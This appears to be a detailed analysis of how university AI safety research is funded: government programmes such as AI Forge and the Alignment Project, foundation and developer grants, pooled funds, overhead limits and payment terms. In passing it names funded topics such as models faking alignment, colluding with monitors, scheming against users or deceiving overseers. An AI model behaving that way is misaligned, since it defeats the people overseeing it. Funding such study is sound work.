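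Companies helped choose AI Forge's challenges, so developers had a say in the first of the four decisions, the research question, before any university applied. They could not choose alone, because the eight companies, which compete with one another, had to agree with more than 15 agencies that have good reason to want models tested rigorously. The challenges are also broad enough for a team to propose work that would embarrass a developer. But it would have been hard to add a question that no company wanted, and the medical evidence suggests that much of the effect of sponsorship comes from the choice of question.

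The other decisions depend on the Governing Council, which selects projects and hears their results. GovSignals' description of the programme lists government sponsors and universities but not companies or council members, so an applicant cannot tell whether a developer will vote on a proposal to test its own model. A developer with a vote can help reject such a project without giving a reason. Requiring company representatives to leave the room for these votes would solve most of this problem, and applicants could reasonably ask for such a rule.

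DARPA tells companies that they can "expand national security credibility", draw on talented academics and help to shape how others verify future AI systems. A company therefore benefits from joining even if no project finds anything useful about its models, and it gains influence over the methods that outsiders will use to check them. These incentives may be necessary to get frontier companies to join a voluntary programme, but that influence is a reason to have at least some safety research funded by bodies on which the companies have no seat.

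### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada runs safety research proposed by academics separately from research directed by the government. When it founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, it promised C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the part of the programme in which academics propose the work, while the National Research Council of Canada, a government laboratory, leads the government's projects. Academics with unusual questions therefore do not have to compete directly with departments that want practical answers. CIFAR's first small awards were worth about C$100,000 each, similar in size to Britain's seed grants.

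The European Union offers longer support. The European Research Council's Starting Grants go to early-career researchers of any nationality who will work in an EU country or an associated one. Panels of scientists judge the person and the idea, without a list of approved topics. Unlike an Alignment Project award, the grant can usually move with the researcher to another eligible university. However, the council reserves no money for AI safety, so a proposal to study deception in language models competes with proposals from the rest of computer science. In the EU's collaborative calls, the European Commission sets the topics, and applicants normally need partners in at least three countries. These partnerships take months to arrange but spread the work beyond a single laboratory.

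In 2022, Singapore's government committed S$50 million to a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and in 2024 it designated the centre the national AI safety institute. The centre's researchers can plan around an institution instead of a series of grant competitions. The arrangement is less helpful to researchers at other universities if the centre's leaders do not share their views.

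### Research council or security agency

A professor who wants to publish a study critical of a particular developer will usually do better with a research council. Its reviewers are mostly academics, its staff don't need to stay on good terms with AI companies, and its grants last longer. However, the grants are harder to win and rarely come with access to a model.

A security agency can bargain with developers in ways a professor cannot, because companies want its business and good opinion. It also knows what its staff would do with the results. The people who shared Marge's letter *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, welcomed the programme because they thought it would help AI alignment research reach government and military users.

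The drawback of AI Forge is its narrower idea of safety. It focuses on whether a system will carry out a mission reliably under attack, and a system that does so can still harm the people it is used on. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director at NSF, said that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. Many of the same methods would also help civilian users, since an explanation of why a model failed is useful wherever the model runs. But a team concerned about how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, for example, has little reason to apply. Some academics will also refuse military money on principle, and a laboratory that takes it may lose students who feel the same way.

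### Open calls, set agendas and the length of awards

An open call lets researchers investigate problems that the funder has not noticed, which is a considerable advantage when new models keep misbehaving in new ways. Its weakness is that many good projects may produce results that can't be combined, with a dozen teams measuring the same failure by incompatible methods. A set research agenda can prevent that, and it gives academics some assurance that somebody wants the answer. It works best when the people writing it understand the problem but have no stake in the result. Developers understand the problem better than almost anyone but do have a stake, so their presence at the workshop was both useful and worrying.

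One-year awards suit some AI research. A test of a current model may be out of date in 18 months, and an experienced team with postdocs in place can do a lot in a year. The short awards are a problem mostly for students. A five-year doctorate would need five consecutive awards, and AI Forge's managers would revise the challenges about ten times in that period. A student who began on one of the original 15 challenges might see it dropped before finishing a first paper.

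A research group can reduce the risk from short awards by paying doctoral students from its longest grant and using one-year money for postdocs, engineers and experiments that it could stop without jeopardising anyone's degree. Funders could promise a review in month nine of a one-year project and set aside money to continue the projects that pass. This would cost less than making every award longer, and staff would know whether their project would continue before their contracts ended. Without a promised review, the lead researcher probably has to start writing the next application about halfway through the year.

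### When the mandate or the money changes

Public programmes can change direction faster than research projects can. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to fund universities, but researchers studying bias could no longer expect it to prioritise the subject, however good their proposals.

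The American centre has changed more. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to a NIST staff presentation (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into CAISI and make it industry's main point of contact for testing commercial systems. Its current name, CAISSI, follows a presidential order telling federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", which is described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's page for CAISSI says its mandate stresses "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and includes resisting what the page calls burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre may be less interested than the Safety Institute was in working with researchers who study harms that are slower or harder to demonstrate.

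In November 2026 the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the US AI safety centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told AP that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had earlier reported a plan to move three senior officials there.

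Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen without necessarily stopping AI Forge, which DARPA leads and which still names the centre as a partner. But academics who had counted on the centre to publish evaluations, or to take up their methods, have less to rely on than they did a year earlier.

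Even a signed grant can be terminated, as many existing NSF awards were in 2025. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, initiated terminations and that the White House also flagged awards to cut. People outside NSF therefore helped decide which peer-reviewed projects kept their funding.

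Federal grant rules let an agency end an award, to the extent the law allows, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", even if the researcher has done nothing wrong. In August 2025 a presidential order went further, telling agencies to have senior appointees review new awards and to add terms that let the government terminate for convenience, meaning without having to show fault. A research office should look for both provisions before anyone hires staff. It can rarely remove them, but it can ask how much notice the agency must give and which costs the university can recover.

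If an agency ends a three-year grant in month ten, the university can normally claim allowable costs up to that point and some of the expense of closing the project down. If the grant was paying for a doctoral student, the university still has to find 26 months of salary elsewhere or let the student go. In AI Forge, universities hold subcontracts from Riverside Research. If DARPA stopped paying Riverside, those subcontracts would probably end too, even if each university had met every deadline.

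## Foundation grants, developer money and pooled funds

University safety researchers get private money from foundations, directly from developers, and from pooled funds that combine contributions from companies, foundations and governments. These sources overlap. The foundation Schmidt Sciences runs its own grant programme and pays into two pooled funds, and the OpenAI Foundation, one of the field's largest new donors, owns part of a developer.

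### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and supports causes from malaria research to AI safety. The *Event Recap* (2026) by Ohio State's TDAI, a data analytics institute, reports that the foundation has given more than $4 billion in grants since 2014.

Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million over five months through its *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety, which closed in 2025. That was twice the planned budget of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which the foundation had also helped to fund. Its staff, with help from technical advisers, listed 21 research areas. They marked eight as priorities, including experiments on models that only pretend to have absorbed their training. They set a higher bar for three others, including entirely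 new approaches to keeping superintelligent systems under control. The staff acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects they already knew.

The foundation also looks for projects itself. According to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, the team assesses a topic by its importance, how few people work on it and how much progress seems possible. The team also interviews outside experts, then pitches the work to people who might do it. A professor may therefore win a grant to study a question the funder proposed.

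Applicants to the 2025 call began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to answer within two weeks, invited promising applicants to send more detail, and tried to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. A group that took a month to write its full proposal could have had a decision in less than four months. Most awards were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for anything from little more than API credits (prepaid use of a developer's model through its programming interface) to setting up a new professor's laboratory, even for someone still looking for a faculty job.

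The foundation's more recent calls have covered other subjects. A *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, and a competition worth $10–30 million on AI and global health, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), closed in August. In March, according to Ohio State's TDAI, two of the foundation's AI programmes were taking applications at any time, but one funds field-building and the other funds people moving into safety careers. A professor with a technical project probably had to approach the staff directly or wait for another call.

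### Schmidt Sciences

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. It too starts from a written research agenda. In its 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call, the foundation sought proposals on why models still acquire unwanted goals despite safety training, how to measure and correct this, and how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves. Applicants could request up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and sometimes more, for one to three years. The foundation was most interested in large, ambitious projects and preferred teams drawn from several laboratories. It warned that proposals for new benchmarks often fail because applicants cannot show that the benchmark measures the right thing. Proposals were due on 17 May, and the foundation promised decisions in the summer.

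Winners can also get computing time, help from software engineers and credits for developers' models, though the university has to keep its indirect costs to 10%.

Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*. Each gift comes with a simple letter, so the university does not have to negotiate over intellectual property and liability. Later gifts depend on the team's progress and "are not assured". If a professor wins $3 million over three years in equal instalments, the university has a firm commitment for only the first $1 million. Universities that must by law secure a postdoc's whole salary before hiring can ask for several years' money up front. Others have to decide whether to offer a three-year contract with one year of funding.

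### Dependence on a few donors

It is hard to tell how much university safety research these two foundations support, because most papers on foundation models don't name their funders. Their support is easier to trace at individual universities. Ohio State faculty have won more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving, partly for research on whether models might collude with the systems that monitor them, and at least $592,000 from Schmidt Sciences.

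A laboratory's funding may also be less varied than its list of grants suggests. Schmidt Sciences runs its own programme, pays into the two pooled funds described below and manages a joint call with Google. A group with an award from each of these four sources could lose money on all of them if Schmidt Sciences changed its plans. Coefficient Giving announced such a change in February 2026, when it updated another *Request for Proposals*, on AI for forecasting and reasoning, to tell applicants that it was closing its Forecasting Fund. Staff would still assess the proposals already submitted but expected to support fewer than they had announced.

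Concentration of funding also affects which questions researchers study. If the staff of two foundations agree that a line of research is unpromising, the researchers pursuing it have few other private donors to try. The staff may well be right, but they read many of the same papers and consult a small pool of experts, so they could also make the same mistake.

Some donors have invested in developers. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to AI safety research, as the lead investor, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. They may have sold or given away their shares since. A donor with a small stake controls neither the model nor access to it, but profits when the company does well, and so has some reason to prefer research that helps the company over research that embarrasses it. The medical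 comparisons mostly concern companies paying for studies of their own products, so we cannot use them to judge how strong this indirect incentive is.

### Grants, credits and fellowships from developers

Developers' schemes range from broad university programmes to stipends for individuals. In 2025 OpenAI launched NextGenAI, a $50 million programme for universities that covers research and education in general. OODA Loop noted that the launch coincided with reports that the Trump administration was dismissing AI specialists at NSF.

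Anthropic has relied heavily on credits. BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* reports that each participating Canadian institution will receive C$1 million in credits for Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic named eight institutions, including the University of Toronto and three national AI institutes, and told BetaKit that it would have no control over research directions or findings. As a further safeguard, the University of Toronto will choose among the projects itself. *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits* reports that the university's Data Sciences Institute plans a competition modelled on its existing grant programmes, which use scientific review panels.

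Credits are still worth less to a safety researcher than the same sum in cash. They cannot pay a doctoral student, and a team comparing Claude with its rivals needs other money to pay for access to the other models. The stated purpose of the Canadian gift, "beneficial and responsible applications of AI", is also a better fit for a hospital that wants to use Claude than for a group that wants to find its faults, although it doesn't exclude the latter.

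Fellowships support individual researchers instead of laboratories. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a scheme that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's equivalent also provides mentoring. According to the *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, more than 80% of its first fellows produced papers, and more than 40% then joined the company full time. This is an excellent result for young researchers, but it means for universities that the scheme recruits many of the safety researchers it trains.

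Anthropic's largest pledge to outside researchers is $200 million to study how society can prepare for AI's economic effects (*A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million for independent research on AI and teenagers' development (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). Both subjects deserve study, and the research on teenagers could produce findings that OpenAI dislikes, but neither scheme funds academics to find out whether a frontier model deceives its overseers.

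### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could soon outspend every other private funder of safety research. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in March 2026, its chair, Bret Taylor, said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, most of it outside AI safety. Its plans for model safety include independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. A few months later, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers model safety, biological threats, cybersecurity and young people. Zaremba did not name any recipients or say how the money would be divided, but an equal split would give model safety about $32 million, over three times the original size of the developers' AI Safety Fund.

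This is legally foundation money, but *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI, and that the foundation holds about 26% of the company and shares board members with it. A group that studies OpenAI's models should treat the foundation's grants as developer money. The tie matters much less for a group that studies only Google's models, although OpenAI would presumably not object if that group found problems with them.

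### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2023 the four companies set up the AI Safety Fund with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as more than $10 million.

At first, the Meridian Institute, a non-profit organisation, administered the fund independently of the companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian invited the first grantees to apply, without an open competition, to develop new ways of testing models. The fund would pay only for research on deployed models, which excluded studies of unreleased models, where a dangerous ability might first appear.

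Open calls followed in late 2024, and the last closed in January 2025. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began to manage the fund itself. In December, eleven months after the last call closed, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 winners from more than 100 proposals, or at most 11%. They shared just over $5 million, an average of about $455,000 each. Four were universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto.

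The Forum described the selection as rigorous but did not name the people who made it, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers' staff took part. In the fund's favour, several grants support tests that could embarrass the Forum's members, including one on whether AI agents are scheming against their users. However, an arrangement designed to keep the companies at a distance lost its independent administrator through no fault of the researchers. A fund's founders can guard against this by naming an independent successor in advance. The Forum says it will spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

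### The Alignment Project

Alignment research asks how to make AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Project is the clearest example of a pooled fund in this field because governments, foundations and developers all contribute. It began on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors were to back start-ups working on alignment.

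| Type of member | At launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Anthropic, AWS | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations, research bodies and investors | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

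By February 2026 the total had grown by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or 47% of the new money and 21% of the total. National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* reports that Microsoft did not disclose its contribution, and the government's announcements give no figure for Anthropic. The companies' combined share is therefore at least 21%. If the total includes the full £5 million of AWS credits, OpenAI and Amazon account for 39%.

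AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is 59% of the shortlist but at most 7.5% of all applications. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if the 60 projects received the whole pool.

Many winners came from outside mainstream AI research. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Such work needs little from a developer, so a company that objected to it would have few ways to stop it.

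Another award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of the project's expert advisers. The advisers guide the project's research focus, while AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assess full proposals. Google DeepMind isn't listed as a contributor, but one of its research scientists, Sydney Levine, is also an adviser. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a fund can publish who stepped aside from which decision.

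In February, AISI said that a second round would open in the summer, as did the UK government in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect it. By mid-August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gives no reason, but the money may have run out. AISI now describes the whole £27 million as awarded in the first round, which would mean that a second needed new pledges. Any group that had spent the spring preparing an application lost that time, even though the programme had many backers.

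### Who actually pays for a pooled award

In a true pool, nobody can trace an award to a particular contributor, but some of the Alignment Project's awards can be traced. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, reports that CIFAR's Canadian programme funded its two winning projects (Amii, 2026). Developers partly backed the process in which Amii's researchers competed, but CIFAR, a Canadian research body, pays them.

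In 2026, Google DeepMind and Google.org, the company's charitable arm, joined Schmidt Sciences and ARIA in a call with a similar structure, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The call invited proposals on what goes wrong when many AI agents with different owners interact. Awards run for one or two years and go up to $1 million. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn.

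Schmidt Sciences runs the process, but all the funders consider the applications, and any funder that pays for a project may add its own conditions. Google could be the only funder of a winning project. One of the three papers that inspired the call also came from Google DeepMind, so the company helped frame the question. Before accepting, a research office should ask which funder will sign the agreement and whether another could replace it.

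### Comparing the routes

| | Foundation | Developer | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two months from full proposal to decision at Coefficient Giving | Whatever the company chooses | Five months from first deadline to announcement for the Alignment Project; eleven for the AI Safety Fund |
| Scale of awards | $50,000 to $5 million, sometimes more | From a six-month stipend to C$1 million in credits for an institution | £50,000 to £1 million in the Alignment Project |
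| Stability | Depends on one donor; Schmidt Sciences renews year by year | Depends on one company, which need not explain a refusal | One contributor can leave without ending the fund, but later rounds are uncertain |
| Exposure to developers | Usually indirect, through a donor's investments | Direct | Shared among contributors, and greater if developers help to run the fund or select projects |

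Pooled funds are slower partly because more people have to agree. The Alignment Project took applications for six weeks, then assessed them through the autumn and winter. That delay hardly matters for theory, but it could make a proposal obsolete if the developer may replace the model being studied within months. A small foundation grant would suit such a study better.

None of the routes reliably covers a whole doctorate, so students are still best paid from a laboratory's longest grant.

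### Whether to take developer money

The first argument for taking developer money through a pool is that the companies create the risk. If they profit from frontier models, it seems unfair to leave taxpayers and charities with the whole cost of checking them. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, argued instead that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Public money alone would have supported fewer such teams.

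A pool also gives a company less power over any one laboratory. If OpenAI had withdrawn its £5.6 million before the awards, the remaining £21.4 million would have paid for about 47 projects of average size instead of 60. But OpenAI could not have chosen which 13 projects lost funding, as it could with direct gifts.

One argument against pooled funds comes from the Council for Tobacco Research, which pooled money from cigarette companies. The companies all had reason to avoid research on smoking and disease, so combining their money did nothing to protect that research. AI developers compete fiercely, but they also share some interests, such as avoiding evidence that would justify strict regulation. A pool needs contributors who want different answers and someone other than the developers to run it. The Alignment Project is better placed than the AI Safety Fund is now on both counts.

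Companies may also have influence over a government pool. AISI has to ask them for money and relies on them for early access to their models. The British government is also an OpenAI customer, having built a chatbot for small businesses on the company's technology. Nobody has shown that any of this affected an award. The worry is that companies could put pressure on officials instead of professors, and that an official probably wouldn't complain publicly, as a professor might. Capacity also reported industry warnings about relying too heavily on large foreign technology companies, quoting the head of Civo, a British cloud provider that competes with them.

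Researchers who refuse all developer money avoid these doubts and can state in their papers that they take none. Their budgets are smaller as a result, which is easier for a group with secure public funding to manage than for a new one. Even then, a group that studies a closed model still depends on its developer for access. Refusal makes most sense for a group that audits particular developers or advises regulators, because its readers have the most reason to ask who funded the work. A mathematician working on alignment theory needs no company's model, so taking money from a well-run pool carries little risk.

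## Selecting, costing and paying for projects

Once a research group has found a suitable funder, it has to win the award, work out the project's true cost and cover the bills until the money arrives. The Alignment Project is a useful example because AISI published detailed rules for its first round. AISI's *Grants* describes almost the same procedure for the institute's smaller Challenge Fund, so the rules give some idea of what to expect from later AISI academic programmes.

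### From expression of interest to decision

Applicants to the Alignment Project first sent AISI an expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words in it for the problem and approach, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for a rough budget. A professor could apply before getting all the university's approvals, and one university could send any number of distinct proposals. A short form wastes less time when more than nine in ten applications fail. But AISI offered individual feedback only to shortlisted teams, so about 700 others did not learn why they had failed.

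After checking each organisation's eligibility and finances, AISI passed the proposals to its research sponsors, who judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the team's ability to deliver. Requiring proposals to pass on all five prevents a team from winning funding for a brilliant idea it cannot carry out, but it may also exclude risky research, since the most original proposals are often the hardest to prove feasible. The timetable allowed one week for this stage, so twenty people sharing 800 proposals would each have had to read eight every working day.

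Shortlisted teams then had about four weeks to revise their proposals with a sponsor. Before the panel sees a proposal, a sponsor can catch a fatal flaw, such as an experiment that needs far more computing power than the team has budgeted for. Newcomers, such as economists who have never written a proposal on AI safety, benefit most from this help. But a team with a busy sponsor is at a disadvantage, and applicants may adopt a method mainly because their sponsor likes it.

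AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to champion a proposal one has helped to write. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. However, excluding sponsors protected only the second stage. About seven in eight proposals had already failed at the first, where AISI's own reviewers judged them, and never reached the independent panel. The first stage would have been fairer if someone outside AISI had also read borderline proposals.

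Any funder in the coalition could also "review and score applications according to their own criteria". This can help a proposal get funded when one funder badly wants it but the panel finds it odd. It is less fair to applicants, who cannot write for criteria they have not seen, and two equally good proposals may have different chances. Anthropic was one of the funders, so it could have scored a study of its own model unless conflict-of-interest rules prevented it. Publishing each funder's criteria would reduce the unfairness and keep most of the benefit.

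*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, AISI's set of answers for applicants to its earlier programme, explains that people outside both AISI and the research councils would first review every application. An expert panel would then assess the shortlist, and AISI would choose the winners on the panel's advice. This gave unfamiliar ideas a chance with reviewers who did not work for the funder. But outside reviewers are less likely to know which results AISI could use, and the process had no stage for revising a proposal with a sponsor.

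The organisers also said they might use partial randomisation to draw up the shortlist. Reviewers usually accept the clearly strong proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and choose among the rest by lottery. Suppose 300 proposals compete for 40 places, and reviewers judge 15 excellent and 200 too weak. The other 85 would enter a lottery for the remaining 25 places, each with a 29% chance.

A lottery lowers the quality of funded projects very little if reviewers cannot rank the middle group, and it prevents a famous name or a reviewer's personal taste from deciding close calls. It cannot correct bias in how reviewers choose which proposals enter it.

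### What a 10% limit on overheads costs a university

Indirect costs, or overheads, are costs that a university cannot attribute to one project, such as buildings, electricity and the staff who run the payroll. Direct costs, such as a postdoc's salary, belong to a single project. American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government, expressed as a percentage of direct costs. At many large research universities the rate is above 50%, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*.

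The 10% limit on overheads at Schmidt Sciences applies to the whole award, so a $1 million award contains at most $100,000 for overheads and leaves $900,000 for direct costs. If the university has a negotiated rate of 55% and applies it to all $900,000, its full overheads come to $495,000, which is $395,000 more than the award covers.

That figure is close to a worst case, because negotiated rates usually exclude some spending, such as tuition fees and large equipment. If $200,000 of the direct costs were excluded, full recovery would be 55% of $700,000, or $385,000, and the shortfall would be $285,000. Refusing the award would not save the university all of this money, because it has to heat the building anyway. But a university that takes many such awards eventually needs more space and more administrators, and has to pay for them out of other income.

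Professors and their universities have different interests in overhead rates. A professor would have about $645,000 to spend on research from a $1 million federal grant with overheads at 55%, and $900,000 from a $1 million Schmidt Sciences award. The university would receive about $355,000 for overheads from the federal grant but only $100,000 from the Schmidt award, so its research office may have a legitimate reason to hesitate over the latter.

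A university can reduce the shortfall by budgeting as direct costs anything that only the project uses. Schmidt Sciences allows this for staff time, software engineering and cloud computing. A team that rents cloud computing can charge the whole bill to the award, whereas the electricity and cooling for a campus cluster often count as overheads. The university must not charge the same cost twice. It still needs a policy on how large a shortfall it will accept and who covers it.

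In the multi-agent call that Schmidt Sciences runs with Google and others, the Cooperative AI Foundation applies the 10% limit on overheads to projects that Schmidt Sciences funds. So a university may not know how much it can recover in overheads until it learns which funder picked its project.

### Overheads in British programmes

British research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full economic cost, which includes overheads and a share of the time of permanent academic staff. The university covers the other 20%. The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, but which costs are eligible depends partly on how the university claims its overheads. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a university can claim no overheads, overheads at a flat 20% of labour costs, or a figure that it calculates and AISI reviews.

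The table compares these terms for a hypothetical project with £400,000 of direct costs, including £300,000 for salaries. The university's actual overheads for the project are £220,000, so the full cost is £620,000.

| Terms | Funder pays | University's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, calculated overheads accepted in full | £620,000 | None |
| Research council, 80% of full economic cost | £496,000 | £124,000 |
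| Alignment Project, 20% of labour costs | £460,000 | £160,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 10% of the award | £444,000 | £176,000 |
| Alignment Project, no overheads | £400,000 | £220,000 |

The flat 20% needs no supporting documents and AISI can process it much faster, but in this example it would cost the university £160,000, so a professor should ask the research office before choosing it. Only the host university can claim overheads, which makes the scheme less attractive to partners elsewhere.

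AISI also does not pay for contingencies, so a team whose project depends on a commercial model cannot include a reserve in case the developer raises its prices. Foreign universities bear an exchange-rate risk too, because they must convert their budgets into pounds on the day they apply, and AISI pays in pounds. If the pound then fell by 5%, a university with a £600,000 award would lose the equivalent of £30,000 in its own currency. It could reduce the price risk by buying model credits early, if the developer sells them in advance, and the exchange-rate risk by asking its finance office to fix a rate.

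### The American dispute over overheads

In February 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would cap overhead payments at 15% of direct costs. On $900,000 of direct costs, a university would receive at most $135,000 for overheads, instead of the $495,000 in the earlier example. NIH is not a major funder of AI safety research, but the administration tried to impose the same cap at NSF, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense, which includes DARPA. Courts blocked all of these caps.

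An appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH's cap on indirect costs in January 2026. The government let the deadline for appealing to the Supreme Court pass in April, according to *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). In August a judge ordered the government to pay the legal fees of the university association that had defeated the Pentagon's cap, according to *US must pay university group’s legal fees in case over Pentagon research* (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026).

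Universities have therefore kept their negotiated rates, but a high rate could soon make it harder to win a grant. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for all federal grants. Community College Daily's *How federal grantmaking may change* (2026) notes that the proposal sets no new policy on reimbursing overheads. However, Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026) says agencies would have to prefer institutions with lower overhead rates, all else being equal. This could matter at NSF, which funds about one proposal in five and must often choose between proposals of similar quality.

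A temporary spending law signed on 2 September stops OMB from completing the rules before 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Some agencies have not waited. In November, more than 100 organisations wrote to Congress that NSF had proposed a similar rule of its own, as Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports. By early December, OMB was preparing for another temporary spending law that would run to 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Whether the freeze continues depends on what Congress puts in that law. For now, an American university should budget at its negotiated rate and check the terms of each new NSF call.

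Foundations' low limits have also become an argument for cutting federal rates. Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants* reports that in 2017 the first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap at NIH, partly to bring its payments closer to those of private foundations. Congress rejected the idea. Universities can reply that they can afford a foundation's projects only because other funders pay closer to the full cost.

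### Payment in arrears and the final report

The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears against milestones, so the university has to cover the costs first. For example, a university with a £600,000 grant for a 12-month project might spend £50,000 a month, claim each month's costs on the last day of the month, and receive payment 60 days later.

By the end of month three, the university has spent £150,000 and received nothing. It then receives the first £50,000. For the rest of the project it is between £100,000 and £150,000 out of pocket, and the last payment arrives two months after the work ends. The university therefore has to advance up to a quarter of the award. If the funder held back one claim for a month because of a late milestone, that maximum would rise to £200,000.

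Borrowing the money at 5% a year would cost about £6,250, and AISI does not list interest among the costs it will cover. A large university would hardly be affected, but a small research institute with five such awards would have to find £750,000, which could stop it from applying.

AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. If it advanced £150,000 and recovered the money by not paying the last three claims, the university would not need to use its own cash, provided that spending stayed even. A small institution should ask for this when it submits its budget. Other funders put less strain on cash flow. Schmidt Sciences pays in yearly gifts, and American universities can usually draw down federal money as they need it, though some agencies now ask for a reason for each withdrawal. Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department wants grantees to ‘defend the spend’* reports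 that the department limits these explanations to 255 characters.

The wording of milestones matters as much as the timing of payments, because a team should be paid for doing the research whatever the result. For example, a milestone could be to test the method on 1,000 conversations and report how often it worked, rather than to "show that the method detects deception". Milestones that need access to a closed model should also include an alternative, such as repeating the test on an open-weight model, so that a developer's decision about access does not delay salaries.

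The same applies to the final report, which AISI's team reviews to check whether the project has met the agreed outcomes. Papers, code and experiments count as deliverables. Before signing, a research office should make sure that the agreed outcomes allow for a negative result.

### Start dates, doctorates and departures

Universities had two weeks to sign the Alignment Project's funding agreement, and AISI expected work to begin within two weeks of signature. A university that has to hire someone could easily need four months, a third of a 12-month award, to advertise the job, hold interviews and wait for the successful candidate's notice period to end. The date of the decision was also hard to predict. AISI planned to tell applicants by 19 November 2025 but did not publicly name the winners until February.

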